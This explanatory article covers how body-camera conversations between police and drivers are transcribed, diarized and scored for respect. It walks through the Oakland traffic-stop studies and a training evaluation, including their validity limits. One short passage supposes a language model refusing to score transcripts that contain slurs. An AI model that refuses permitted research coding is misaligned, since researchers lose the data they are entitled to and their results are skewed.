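# Measuring bias and escalation in recorded conversations with language models

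## From a recorded conversation to a number

Automated conversation measurement turns recordings of real encounters into numerical scores. One program converts the speech into text, and another scores the text for a quality such as respect. Researchers then compare the scores between groups of people, or use them to predict escalation, the movement of an encounter towards a search, handcuffs or an arrest. Much of the work uses footage from police body cameras. It began with *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017), which scored the speech of officers in Oakland, California.

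Police forces hold far more footage than people can watch. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026), which tests video-analysis systems on British police footage, cites a year-long London trial in which 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totalling 12,212 hours. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* reports that random audits, where supervisors do them, often cover only a limited number of videos each month, and that most footage is stored without review. A program can score all of the footage, but only after several conversions, each of which can distort the result.

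Nobody can observe respect directly. Social scientists call such a concept a construct, and they call the procedure that turns it into a number its operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that people who build computational systems tend to treat the two as the same, and that many of the harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between them. A "respect score" is an operationalization, so evidence is needed to show how well it measures respect.

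### One traffic stop, step by step

In an invented example, an officer pulls over a driver who rolled through a stop sign near a school. The driver says, "Come on, man, I've got kids in the car." The officer answers, "Sorry to hold you up, ma'am. You're fine, just slow down by the school."

The microphone is on the officer's chest, so it picks up the officer clearly but the driver, who is inside a car with traffic going past, less well. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), which describes one system for analysing body-camera footage, lists this difference among the causes of poor transcripts of civilian speech. The system also struggled to separate voices when three or more people talked over each other, which tends to happen in the incidents that police managers most want to review. If the officer switches the camera on late, the recording misses the start of the stop.

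A speech recognizer now produces a transcript. Suppose it outputs "You're fined" where the officer said "You're fine". The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. If a recognizer makes 80 substitutions, 30 insertions and 50 deletions in a passage of 500 words, the rate is 160/500, or 32%. The officer's invented line has fourteen words and one error, a rate of about 7%. That would count as a good transcript, even though the error turns a reassurance into a penalty.

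Such errors are common. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, a linguistic evaluation, places 32.4% of substitutions in its most harmful category, those that change the meaning but still make sense in context. Most of these wrong words also sound like the right ones, so a reader without the recording is unlikely to notice them. In *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*, Field, Verma and colleagues (2023) found that Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer, sometimes filled unclear passages of traffic-stop audio with invented but plausible lines. Their best version had a word error rate of 12–13% on officers' speech and 44–49% on the speech of the people they stopped. Scores for officers' language are therefore based on much more accurate transcripts than scores for drivers' language.

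The next step is diarization, which means working out which speaker said which words. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two branches. One marks the stretches of time in which each voice speaks, and the other puts a start and end time on every word. The system then assigns each word to the speaker whose stretch overlaps it most. Removing background noise helps the system tell voices apart but can also remove detail needed to recognize words, so the system processes two versions of the recording, one for each branch.

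In the invented stop, a diarization error could credit the officer with "Come on, man". Real systems often make this kind of mistake, even when they get most of the words right. The systems that Mustafa and Husain tested had word error rates of only 5.7% to 13.7%, yet they failed to assign between 27.7% and 47.6% of utterances to the correct role of officer, member of the public or other. Those failures include speech the systems missed altogether. The test used only 27 public recordings, mostly from news outlets, so the exact figures may not carry over to routine footage. Field and colleagues saw a similar problem in American traffic stops, where the error rate on officers' speech rose from 12.8% to 31.5% when a program, rather than a person, identified the passages in which the officer was talking.

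The researchers draw a sample of utterances from the transcript and ask people, called annotators, to rate them. Say ten annotators rate the respect in the officer's line from 1 to 4, and their ratings average 3.4. The researchers use these averages as reference labels to train or check a program. But annotators who read only text cannot hear a sneer, and those who do not see the driver's preceding words may misjudge the reply. An average can also hide a consistent disagreement between two groups of annotators. And a small random sample may contain hardly any insults, the utterances that matter most, so a program trained on it has few examples to learn from.

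### Three kinds of classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category or gives it a score. The oldest kind in this field counts words and phrases. Researchers choose features such as apologies, formal titles and reassurances, count them in each utterance, and fit a regression to find the weights that best reproduce the human ratings. With invented weights, the officer's line might start from 2.5 and gain 0.4 for "sorry", 0.2 for "ma'am" and 0.3 for "you're fine", for a score of 3.4. If the recognizer outputs "fined" instead of "fine", the reassurance is lost and the score falls to 3.1. If diarization also attributes the driver's "man" to the officer, an informal title with a weight of −0.4, the score falls to 2.7. These errors change the score even though the officer's behavior is the same, but researchers can trace their effect by inspecting the weights. The weakness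 of counting is that "Sorry, ma'am, not my problem" also earns points for an apology and a title.

Researchers can instead fine-tune a language model, which is a program trained to predict words across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning means training it further on labelled examples, here the rated utterances, so that its output matches the annotators' judgments. A fine-tuned model can pick up context that a count misses, such as the dismissive tone of "not my problem". According to *Using machine learning and natural language processing to analyze body-worn camera footage*, a project page on New York police recordings, the counting models are easier to interpret and their probabilities are dependable enough for auditing, while the fine-tuned models capture subtler patterns but are less transparent. Researchers have to test either kind of model on conversations that were not used in training.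 In cross-validation, they do this repeatedly, holding back a different portion of the data each time.

In the newest approach, a researcher skips training and gives a large language model the transcript with an instruction such as "Rate the officer's respect from 1 to 4. Answer only with a number." *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) surveys published uses of such models and describes the choices this procedure involves. The prompt may contain only instructions (zero-shot) or also a few labelled examples (few-shot). The researcher also has to choose the model and its settings, and decide how to extract a number when the output is a paragraph. Small changes to any of these can shift the results unpredictably. If the prompt doesn't define respect, the definition comes from patterns the model learned in training, and nobody can inspect it.

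Researchers also need a rule for texts that the model refuses to score. Some discard these texts, and others repeat the request until the model gives a number. A model might well refuse to score police transcripts full of slurs, and discarding those would remove the least respectful stops from the data.

Prompting removes the need for training labels, but researchers still need human labels to find out whether the scores are any good.

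### From scores to a comparison of groups

A stop contains many utterances, and the researcher has to combine their scores. Averaging, the obvious choice, can hide a single insult. If thirty-nine of an officer's forty utterances score 3.2 and the other is an insult that scores 1, the average is about 3.15, almost the same as for a stop with no insult. The minimum score, or the share of utterances below some threshold, would distinguish these stops but would also give more weight to a single transcription error.

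The last step is a regression, a statistical model that relates the score to several characteristics of the stop at once:

score = a + b × group + c × controls + error

Here "group" might be 1 for Black drivers and 0 for white drivers, and the controls might include the offence, the place and the driver's age. The coefficient b is the difference between groups that remains after adjusting for the controls. Utterances from the same stop or the same officer are related, so the model must account for this, or the result will look more certain than it is. Leaving out the offence may mix different kinds of stop in the comparison. If officers search one group's cars more readily, controlling for whether the officer searched the car can remove part of the unequal treatment from the estimate.

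Measurement error enters the comparison in a simple way:

measured gap = true gap + difference in average error

Errors that average out equally in both groups make b less precise but do not shift it up or down. Differential error, whose size or direction varies by group, does shift b. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of self-reported height on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so the profiles misrepresent the height difference between them. In the traffic-stop case, suppose that a misassigned line lowers a stop's score by 0.4 points and that this happens in 30% of stops of Black drivers and 20% of stops of white drivers. The regression will show a gap of 0.04 points even if officers spoke to everyone identically. A larger sample will not remove this false gap and will make it look more certain.

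### Counting a classifier's mistakes

Some studies use a classifier to give each stop a yes-or-no label, such as whether the officer was disrespectful, instead of a score. The classifier's accuracy is the share of all its labels that are correct. Recall is the share of truly disrespectful stops that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged stops that are truly disrespectful. The base rate is the share of all stops in the material that are disrespectful.

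The table shows one hypothetical classifier applied to two sets of 1,000 stops. In both sets, it flags 80% of the disrespectful stops and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Balanced test set | Ordinary stops |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespectful stops (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 50 (5%) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Missed | 100 | 10 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 450 | 855 |
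| Accuracy | 85% | 89.5% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |

Accuracy is higher on ordinary stops, yet seven flags in ten are false. A program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on those stops but miss every real case. Published precision figures therefore mean little without the base rate of the test material. Mustafa and Husain point to the same effect in their study, where a language model checked whether the footage supported each event that a video system had reported. People judged 25 of the 100 events unsupported, and the model caught 24 of them. It also rejected three of the 75 supported events, and those mistakes alone lowered its precision on unsupported events to 88.9%.

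Many classifiers give a probability instead of a label. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match actual frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the stops it gives a probability of 0.3 will be disrespectful. A classifier trained on the balanced set will usually give probabilities that are too high on ordinary stops. It may still rank them in the right order, which is enough for deciding which videos to watch first but not for estimating how many disrespectful stops a department has.

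### Whether the score measures respect

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the human labels are correct. Whether the labels and scores measure respect at all is a question of reliability and validity.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results. If the same annotators rate the officer's line again a month later and give similar ratings, the measurement has test-retest reliability. If different annotators give similar ratings, it has inter-rater reliability. Jacobs and Wallach recall a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a jump far too large to reflect his teaching. But a reliable measurement can still be wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best prompted models gave each transcript the same code in all seven runs, but agreed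 with an expert standard only 87% to 93% of the time. More runs would not remove the remaining disagreements. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as evaluators, distinguishes this kind of systematic error from random error, which can be averaged out over repeated measurements.

Validity concerns whether the measure captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide the evidence into several kinds, six of which apply directly to a respect score:

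- Face validity: the scores look plausible. Someone who reads the twenty highest-scoring and twenty lowest-scoring stops should find courtesy in one pile and rudeness in the other.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with an accepted measure of the same construct. For respect, this usually means a fresh set of human ratings.
- Discriminant validity: the scores do not track some neighbouring construct instead. A score that rises with every "sir", however icy the sentence around it, measures formality.
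- Content validity: the measure covers all the relevant parts of the construct. Respect includes listening and tone of voice, and a program that reads only the officer's words misses both.
- Predictive validity: the scores relate to outside facts that they should relate to and that played no part in building them. Drivers whose stops score low should file more complaints about rudeness.
- Hypothesis validity: the scores support well-founded expectations about the construct. Officers should score higher after training in respectful communication.

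Jacobs and Wallach add a seventh consideration, the consequences of using the measurements. In a police force, for example, officers might learn to say "ma'am" more often without changing anything else.

No single kind of evidence is enough to validate a measure. If annotators mistake formality for respect, a classifier can copy the mistake and still pass the convergent test, because its scores agree with theirs. Discriminant evidence would expose the mistake. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes one such check, which tests whether a measure predicts outcomes tied to its own construct better than outcomes tied to a neighbouring one. The paper uses the example of a tool that must distinguish depression from anxiety. In the same way, a respect score should predict complaints about rudeness better than it predicts, say, how closely officers keep to a scripted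 greeting.

Tests of hypothesis validity can be circular. In *Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training*, Camp, Voigt and colleagues (2024) found that Oakland officers used about 3.4 of five recommended respectful acts per stop after a training course, up from about three before it. A sound measure would show this rise if the training worked, but the rise cannot prove both that the measure is sound and that the training worked, since each inference assumes the other's conclusion. The measure in that study has separate support, because the acts were concrete (a greeting, a stated reason for the stop) and trained coders identified two of the five by hand.

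### Disparity, unequal treatment and intent

Suppose the score is valid and the regression shows less respect towards Black drivers. People then often confuse three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that there is a disparity, meaning a measured difference in language between the groups, whatever its cause. To support this claim, researchers need a sample that represents the stops they want to describe, a realistic estimate of uncertainty, and a check that transcription, diarization and scoring work equally well for both groups.

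A stronger claim is bias in conduct, meaning that officers treat drivers differently because of their group. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) states that differences in outcome do not by themselves establish even the presence of discrimination. Stops of Black drivers might, for example, happen more often at night or involve different offences. The council's chapter *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination* describes the missing evidence as the answer to a counterfactual question, namely what would have happened to the same person had he or she been white. Randomized experiments answer such questions best, as the National Research Council notes, but nobody can randomly assign a driver's race at a traffic stop, so researchers compare similar stops instead. They can also look at an officer's first words, spoken before the driver has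 said anything that might have provoked them.

Some scholars reject this framing. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) argues that it is wrong to think of race as something one could change in an otherwise identical person. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) questions the common inference from "the effect of perceived race" to "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone worse because of race. If part of what race means in a city is where people live and how police patrol there, then a researcher who controls for neighbourhood has already taken a position on what counts as unequal treatment. The National Research Council's definition allows for this by including harm that comes from poorly justified factors other than race. A habit of speaking curtly to everyone in certain districts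 could qualify, even if officers there were equally curt to white drivers.

Scores cannot establish intent, which can decide a case in American law. The National Research Council explains that the Constitution forbids racial discrimination by governments only when it is intentional, and that knowing a practice will harm a group does not make the harm intentional. Some statutes go further, notably in employment, where a practice with unequal effects can be unlawful without proof of motive. An officer who is curt with Black drivers out of hostility and one who is curt out of unexamined habit may produce identical transcripts, which a classifier will score the same. Evidence of intent therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as written policies, messages between officers, testimony, or official explanations that turn out to be false.

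## Officer respect in Oakland traffic stops

The Oakland study grew out of a federal order that required the city's police department to collect and analyze data on its stops by race. Stanford News reports that in 2014 the city contracted with Jennifer Eberhardt, a Stanford psychologist, and her team to help it comply. Until then, people had mostly used body-camera footage to establish what happened in a single violent incident. Eberhardt's team wanted to know how officers talk during ordinary stops and whether they talk differently to Black and white drivers.

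Voigt and colleagues used vehicle stops from April 2014. Officers stopped Black and white drivers 1,440 times that month, and 981 of those stops (68.1%) met the researchers' criteria. These stops involved 682 Black drivers, 299 white drivers and 245 officers. The 183 hours of footage gave 36,738 usable officer utterances, about 37 per stop. Professional transcribers typed the words while watching the video and marked who was speaking, so the transcripts have no speech-recognition errors. The researchers then removed everything officers said to dispatchers or to each other.

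People rated a small sample of utterances, a statistical model learned to predict their ratings, and the model then scored every utterance in the month's transcripts.

### People rate 414 utterances

The sample contained 414 utterances, about 1% of the total, 312 addressed to Black drivers and 102 to white drivers. Seventy participants each read 60, so at least ten people rated each utterance. They saw the officer's words and what the driver had said immediately before, with names and places removed, but were not told the driver's race or gender. They rated how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was on four-point scales. Voigt and colleagues sampled only utterances of at least five words. The model later scored the whole month, which presumably included many curt one-word remarks of a kind it had not been trained on.

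To measure agreement, the researchers used Cronbach's alpha, which shows how dependable the combined rating of a group of raters is:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of each rater's variance / variance of the summed ratings)

Here k is the number of raters. If their ratings rise and fall together, the variance of the summed ratings is much larger than the sum of the individual variances, and alpha approaches 1. Across the five scales, alpha ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, which the article describes as moderate to high. But alpha also rises with the number of raters. The average of the ten raters was fairly stable even though individuals often disagreed. With ten raters, an alpha of 0.73 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.21 between pairs of raters, and 0.91 to about 0.50.

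The racial gap was already visible at this stage. On the four-point scales, utterances to Black drivers scored 0.23 points lower for respect (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.34), 0.26 lower for impartiality and 0.16 lower for formality.

Because the five ratings overlapped, the researchers combined them with principal component analysis, a method that finds the few weighted combinations of variables that capture most of their variation. Two combinations captured 93.2% of the variation. The larger one, which the researchers named Respect, accounted for 71.3%. Voigt's *Computing Social Meaning* lists its weights as 0.50 for impartial, 0.49 for polite, 0.47 each for friendly and respectful, and 0.27 for formal. The study's Respect score therefore gives friendliness the same weight as respectfulness. The other combination, Formality, consisted mainly of the formal rating (0.91), with a negative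 weight on friendliness.

Officers were equally formal with Black and white drivers, but scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on Respect with white drivers. The confidence interval for that gap (0.00 to 0.33) only just excluded zero. These results are some evidence that Respect and Formality measure different things, and they count against the idea that officers were simply more casual with Black drivers.

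### A model learns from the ratings

Voigt and colleagues used linguistic theories of politeness to predict the ratings. In these theories, a request threatens the listener's freedom or self-image, and polite speakers soften the threat. They can acknowledge the imposition by apologizing, saying "please" or hedging a command, or show that they value the listener with a greeting, a formal title or a wish for a safe drive. The researchers wrote rules to detect 32 features of officers' speech. Most were politeness strategies like these, but they also included stumbling speech and orders to keep "hands on the wheel", two possible signs of officer anxiety.

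The model was an ordinary linear regression. It used the logarithm of each feature's count, so a second "sorry" adds less than the first, and the researchers kept only features that noticeably improved the fit. Apologies, gratitude, reassurance and concern for safety raised the score, while informal titles and stumbles lowered it. Voigt (2019), in *Computational linguistic models of police-community interaction*, reports that apologies and reassurance had the strongest influence. Some scored utterances show how the weights combine:

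| Officer's words | Score | Recognizable features |
|---|---|---|
| "… No problem. Thank you very much, sir." | 2.07 | Reassurance, gratitude, formal title |
| "There you go, ma'am. Drive safe, please." | 1.21 | Formal title, safety, "please" |
| "Sorry to stop you. My name's Officer [name] …" | 0.84 | Apology, introduction |
| "All right, my man. …" (then an order about hands) | −0.51 | Informal title, hands on the wheel |
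| "So let me see that registration stuff, bro." | −1.03 | Informal title, bare command |

Zero is roughly the average of the rated sample, so a negative score means less respectful than average, but may still be civil. The linguist Dan Jurafsky, who co-wrote the study, told Stanford News that nobody swore.

The model explained about a quarter of the variation in the Respect ratings (R² = 0.258). The article describes this figure as adjusted, meaning that it is penalized for extra features but calculated on the same utterances used to fit the model. Jurafsky (2018), in *Does This Vehicle Belong to You?*, describes it as cross-validated, which is a harder test because it uses utterances held out from fitting. The difference matters because picking the best of 32 features can fit chance patterns in 414 utterances.

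The paper also reports that the model agrees with the average human about as well as humans agree with each other. The model's typical error was 0.840, and a single rater's error against the other raters was 0.842. Individual raters agreed only loosely, so this is an easy standard to meet. The model did worse on Formality, with an error of 0.882 against 0.764 for the average rater. According to Zhang's slides for a statistics reading group, *Language from policy body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (2019), more flexible methods did not help, which suggests that the limit lies in the features or the ratings rather than the choice of regression.

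A weak model can still compare groups well enough, because random errors largely cancel over tens of thousands of utterances. An individual officer's score for one stop is much less reliable and doesn't justify disciplining the officer.

### Scoring the whole month

In the last stage, the model scored all 36,738 utterances, and a regression related the scores to the driver's race. It controlled for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, whether the officer searched the car, and whether the stop ended in a warning, citation or arrest. It also accounted for similarity among utterances from the same stop or officer. Utterances to white drivers scored 0.05 higher (0.03 to 0.08). For comparison, scores were 0.04 higher in stops that ended in a citation and 0.08 lower in stops with a search.

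These differences are small, which is why the paper's summary uses more striking figures. White drivers were 57% more likely than Black drivers to hear an utterance from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth. If those percentages apply per utterance, and about 70% of utterances went to Black drivers, roughly 13% of what officers said to white drivers fell in the most respectful tenth, compared with 8.5% for Black drivers. For the least respectful tenth, the shares would be about 7% and 11%. In an NBC Bay Area report by Ellison, Eberhardt described the language as respectful overall.

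Voigt and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Officers might speak more curtly about serious offences. Oakland officers rated the severity of the offence in 869 stops, and adjusting for their ratings changed little. Jurafsky's slides show that Black drivers' offences were in fact slightly less severe on average, 2.17 against 2.38 on a four-point scale.
- Searches and arrests might account for the gap. It persisted in the 781 stops that involved neither.
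- Officers might be curt in certain districts. Neither the local crime rate nor the density of businesses had a significant effect in the 965 stops with location data.
- A few hostile officers might produce the whole difference. Among the 90 officers who stopped both Black and white drivers, the individual gaps formed a roughly normal distribution, with no small group of extreme cases that could explain the result.

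The control for how a stop ended is more questionable because, as Zhang points out, the driver's race may have influenced the outcome. Suppose officers give white drivers a warning for offences that earn Black drivers a citation. The white drivers who are cited will then have committed worse offences, on average, than the Black drivers who are cited, so comparing the two groups is unfair. Zhang still calls the unadjusted averages compelling, and they do not depend on this control.

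The third stage shows that the pattern found in the first extends across the month and among officers, but it isn't independent evidence that the pattern is one of respect. Camp, in SPSP's *What body cameras reveal about respect and race*, writes that human raters and algorithms agreed. However, the algorithm learned from those raters, using utterances from the same stops, so it was almost bound to agree with them and would reproduce any consistent mistake they made.

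The article also reports that a program given only the officer's words could correctly guess the driver's race in over two-thirds of cases, compared with half by chance. This result isn't specific evidence of a difference in respect, because officers might talk to the two groups about different offences or places.

Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017) provide their code and anonymized numerical data in *PNAS 2017 Replication Code and Data*, but withhold the transcripts for privacy reasons. Outsiders can therefore rerun the regressions but can't read what the officers said.

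### What the readers missed

Transcripts leave out tone of voice. Camp describes a stop in which an officer asked a young Black man about a broken taillight and, when the driver looked puzzled, replied, "Your. Left. Rear. Tail. Light. Yeah?", drawing out each syllable as though talking to a child. A transcript would show only a question about a light. Transcripts also make stumbles such as "that- that's" look odd, though they pass unnoticed in speech.

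Heather Mac Donald, the author of *The War on Cops*, criticized the use of those stumbles soon after the study came out. In City Journal's *Conjuring Disrespect*, she ridicules the idea that "uh" and "that, that's" could convey different amounts of respect. Voigt and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply, but they had reported in the original article that all their results held when they removed both the stumbles and the "hands on the wheel" orders from the model. The stumbles do have little face validity, but the gap does not depend on them.

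Zhang asks whether the driver's preceding line might have revealed the driver's race, which would undermine the blinding, and whether the raters were typical. According to Voigt's slides, the raters were Stanford undergraduates, who differ from the people Oakland police stop most. The team repeated the rating task with customers at a Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) office, and Jurafsky reports the same gap in a large, racially diverse sample, regardless of the participants' own race. That is reassuring about the average rating, but *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (2026) describes both shared and differing views of respect among a varied group of people who rated Los Angeles stops.

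The score measures respect as an outside reader perceives it in an officer's words, since none of the raters had been in the stops. Camp and his co-authors later wrote in their training study that how closely officers' language matches drivers' own impressions is an open question, and that earlier research on it is mixed.

### Whether drivers' behavior explains the gap

Voigt and colleagues accept that drivers' language and behavior could prompt part of the disparity in officers' respect, especially in a city with a long history of tension, but give two reasons why they cannot be the only cause. The raters saw the driver's preceding line and still found a gap. The gap also appeared in the first 5% of each stop, before the driver had said much.

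Both arguments are sound but limited. One preceding line does not show how the conversation had gone up to that point, or what the driver was doing. The average stop lasted about eleven minutes, so its first 5% is roughly half a minute, long enough for the driver to sigh or answer sharply. Officers may also know something before they speak. In one transcript Jurafsky presents, the officer mentions a registration problem to the dispatcher before greeting the driver. Removing the stops with searches and arrests addresses the most serious of these cases, but not every difference in what officers knew.

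Voigt's 2019 dissertation offers better evidence. He classified what drivers did in conversation, such as admitting fault, rejecting it or deflecting a question, and found them overwhelmingly compliant, which makes provocation a weaker explanation for the gap. When drivers did resist, officers responded differently to Black and white drivers. This comes closer to comparing drivers who behaved the same way, although a category such as "rejecting fault" can include both a mild correction and a shout.

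The gap also widened during the stop, because officers became more respectful over time, and faster with white drivers. Unequal treatment could produce that pattern, but so could officers and drivers reacting to each other's mood. In Jurafsky's preliminary results, drivers used fewer angry words in the second half of a stop when the officer had been more respectful in the first half. But if a driver was angry from the start, that could explain both the officer's lower respect and the driver's later angry words.

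Eberhardt told Stanford News that the findings are "not proof of bias or wrongdoing on the part of individual officers". Jurafsky also writes in his slides that disparities do not necessarily mean racial bias, but concludes that the analysis confirms reports of "disparate treatment" of Black Americans. The evidence establishes a disparity in one department in one month. The checks on offences, searches and opening words make it plausible that unequal treatment explains at least part of the disparity, but they don't measure how much. The City of Oakland's *Stanford University Releases Results of Groundbreaking Analysis* (2017) reports that the department began procedural justice training, which teaches officers to be fair and respectful, in May 2014, the month after the recordings.

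### Tone of voice

In 2021 Camp, Voigt, Jurafsky and Eberhardt published a study of officers' tone of voice, which transcripts leave out. They took clips of officers speaking to male drivers, cut the drivers' speech, and filtered out the higher frequencies to make the words unintelligible while preserving pitch, rhythm and loudness. The University of Michigan's *Racial disparities in police officers’ tone of voice can undermine trust* (2021) describes 450 recordings, each about 12 seconds long, of more than 100 officers. Listeners who did not know the driver's race rated how friendly, respectful and at ease the officer sounded.

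Listeners rated officers more favourably on all three measures when the driver was white. Jurafsky called the effect small but significant in the pilot study. In his dissertation, Voigt modelled such ratings from simple properties of the sound and found that listeners preferred lower, quieter and slower speech. He thinks they were responding largely to how anxious the officer sounded. Nervous and contemptuous officers may therefore both score low, though the two problems call for different remedies.

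The result supports the 2017 study because the two studies have different weaknesses. Listeners in the tone study could not make out the words, so they could not react to "bro" or to a transcribed stumble. They also could not guess the driver's race from the driver's voice, which had been removed. But removing the driver also removed context. If a driver had just insulted the officer, readers in 2017 might have seen the insult and made allowances, while listeners in 2021 heard only the strained reply. The tone study therefore does less to rule out the driver's own behavior as a cause. Its listeners might also have guessed the officer's race or gender from the sound, as the University of Michigan's *Black drivers get less respect from cops* notes.

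The team also tested whether tone matters to the public. Nearly 250 customers at a DMV office each listened to 20 clips from one police department. Half heard officers talking to Black men and half heard them talking to white men, without being told. Those who heard officers talking to Black men expressed less trust in the department. Because the researchers controlled what people heard, this difference in trust is much easier to attribute to the officers' voices than anything in the roadside data is. In later work, Camp found that Black and white listeners agreed about particular clips, but Black listeners were more likely to extend their impression to the whole department, according to the University of Michigan's *Police body cams can measure effects of officer communication training* (2024).

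### Detecting what officers do in a stop

Whether an officer gave a reason for the stop is less a matter of judgment than whether the officer was respectful. In 2018, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Camilla Griffiths and colleagues developed a program to find "institutional dialog acts", the standard moves of a traffic stop, such as giving the reason for it, asking for documents, issuing a citation or asking who owns the car. According to Jurafsky's slides, people labelled 4,245 turns from 113 stops with 21 kinds of act. A classifier then learned to recognize the acts from the words, their grammar and the position of the turn in the conversation.

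The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are. The score depended on the question and on the quality of the transcript:

| Input | Which act is in this turn? | Does the act occur anywhere in the stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 78% | 89% |
| Speech recognizer, human-marked turns | 65% | 84% |
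| Speech recognizer, machine-marked turns | 60% | 81% |

Automatic transcription lowered the program's performance by 18 points when it had to label each turn, but by only eight when it had to say whether something happened at all. If an officer explains the reason for a stop twice, the program can miss one explanation and still detect the other. A department that wants to check whether officers explain their stops could therefore use much rougher transcripts than a researcher who wants to know when they explain them.

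The team ran the classifier on about 900 Oakland stops. In the preliminary results, officers told Black drivers the reason for the stop later, often after asking for a license, and asked them more often whether the car was theirs. Officers were also twice as likely to tell Black drivers that they were getting a break, although both groups were equally likely to be let off with a warning. This comparison is unusually informative because it includes both what officers said and what they did. The ownership question is harder to interpret, since an officer may have a reason to ask it when the name on the registration doesn't match the driver's. A full analysis would have to account for such reasons.

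### Testing a training course

The Oakland police built the 2017 results into a four-hour refresher course on procedural justice, and the researchers helped write the module on traffic stops. Officers discussed the findings, watched more and less respectful versions of a stop, and learned five things to do. Camp and colleagues then used body-camera footage to check whether officers did them.

The researchers compared 313 stops from the four weeks before each officer took the course with 302 from the four weeks after. The stops involved 122 officers, none of whom contributed more than 15 stops to either period. Professional transcribers again transcribed the recordings. Graduate students who did not know which period a stop came from coded greetings and explanations of the stop by hand, because officers word these in too many ways for a list of phrases to capture. Word patterns from the 2017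 study detected the other three behaviors. A separate group of assistants then checked everything. In the table, kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.

| Behavior | What counts | Detection and check | Odds ratio after training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | A greeting or introduction at the start | By hand, kappa 0.98 | 1.16 (0.73–1.84) |
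| Reason for the stop | An explicit reason from the officer | By hand, kappa 0.87 | 1.60 (0.98–2.60) |
| Reassurance | At least one phrase such as "no problem" | Word patterns, F1 0.75 | 1.47 (1.02–2.13) |
| Concern for safety | At least one phrase such as "drive safe" | Word patterns, F1 0.89 | 1.81 (1.13–2.90) |
| Formal titles | Formal titles only, never "bro" or "dude" | Word patterns, F1 0.99 | 1.06 (0.69–1.64) |

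An odds ratio above 1 means the behavior became more common, and an interval that includes 1 means chance could explain the change. Only reassurance and concern for safety clearly increased, though the evidence for an increase in giving a reason was only slightly weaker. Greetings couldn't increase much because officers already introduced themselves in over 80% of stops.

The average rise of about 0.4 acts per stop came largely from an increase in stops where the officer did all five things. The article describes such stops as over twice as likely after training, based on an odds ratio of 2.25, but odds ratios overstate changes in likelihood. If 20% of stops had all five acts before training (odds of 0.25), an odds ratio of 2.25 would raise the figure to 36%, or 1.8 times as many. The article makes a larger error about inviting the driver to ask questions, which the training module did not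 cover. It says officers became "over two and a half times" as likely to do this, but gives an odds ratio of 1.65.

Without a comparison group of untrained officers, it is harder to tell whether the course caused the change. Officers took the course on different dates over several months, which partly makes up for this because a single event in the city could not have come just before all of those dates. The department assigned officers to dates at random, but after cancellations and rescheduling only 35.8% attended their original session. The stops before and after the course were similar in length, outcome, drivers' demographics and officers' experience.

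A more serious rival explanation is that the two periods contain different officers. Of the 122 officers, 68 appear only before or only after their training. If the later group included more courteous people, the numbers would rise even if no officer changed. When Camp and colleagues compared officers only with themselves, the estimated improvement was 0.14 acts, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.31. That result is compatible with a modest effect or none, and Camp and colleagues say that establishing an effect on individual officers needs more work. The university's news release is less careful and describes the study as evidence that training can improve officers' interactions with the public.

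It is also uncertain whether the course narrowed the racial gap. Officers used more of the five acts with Black drivers after training, and white drivers showed no sign of benefiting more. But only 93 of the 615 stops involved white drivers, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

Titles were an exception. After the course, officers seemed slightly less likely to use only formal titles with Black drivers, while the estimate for white drivers went the other way. Some officers said in feedback that they used informal titles with Black drivers to build rapport. Eberhardt similarly said in 2017 that an officer might have intended to connect with the public. The 2017 model always subtracts points for "bro", so it overstates the gap in respect if some drivers hear the word as an attempt to connect. If they hear it as condescending, the model is right to subtract points and the officers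 are mistaken. Researchers would need to ask drivers to find out how they hear it.

### When officers know which phrases count

The officers in the training study knew which behaviors the course recommended, but did not know that anyone would look for them in their recordings. If a department scored officers routinely, they would know this and could adjust their wording to raise their scores. Under the 2024 rules, saying "drive safe" once at the end of a hostile stop earns the same credit as showing real concern throughout. An officer whose promotion depended on the score could earn all five points by saying about twenty words.

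Even well-meaning officers can make the measure less reliable by using phrases they were taught. The weights come from how people rated phrases that officers used in 2014, before any course taught them. "No problem" may have signalled respect then partly because the officers who said it were considerate in other ways that the raters could sense. Once every officer says it, the phrase is weaker evidence of how considerate the speaker is, and drivers may come to hear it as a script.

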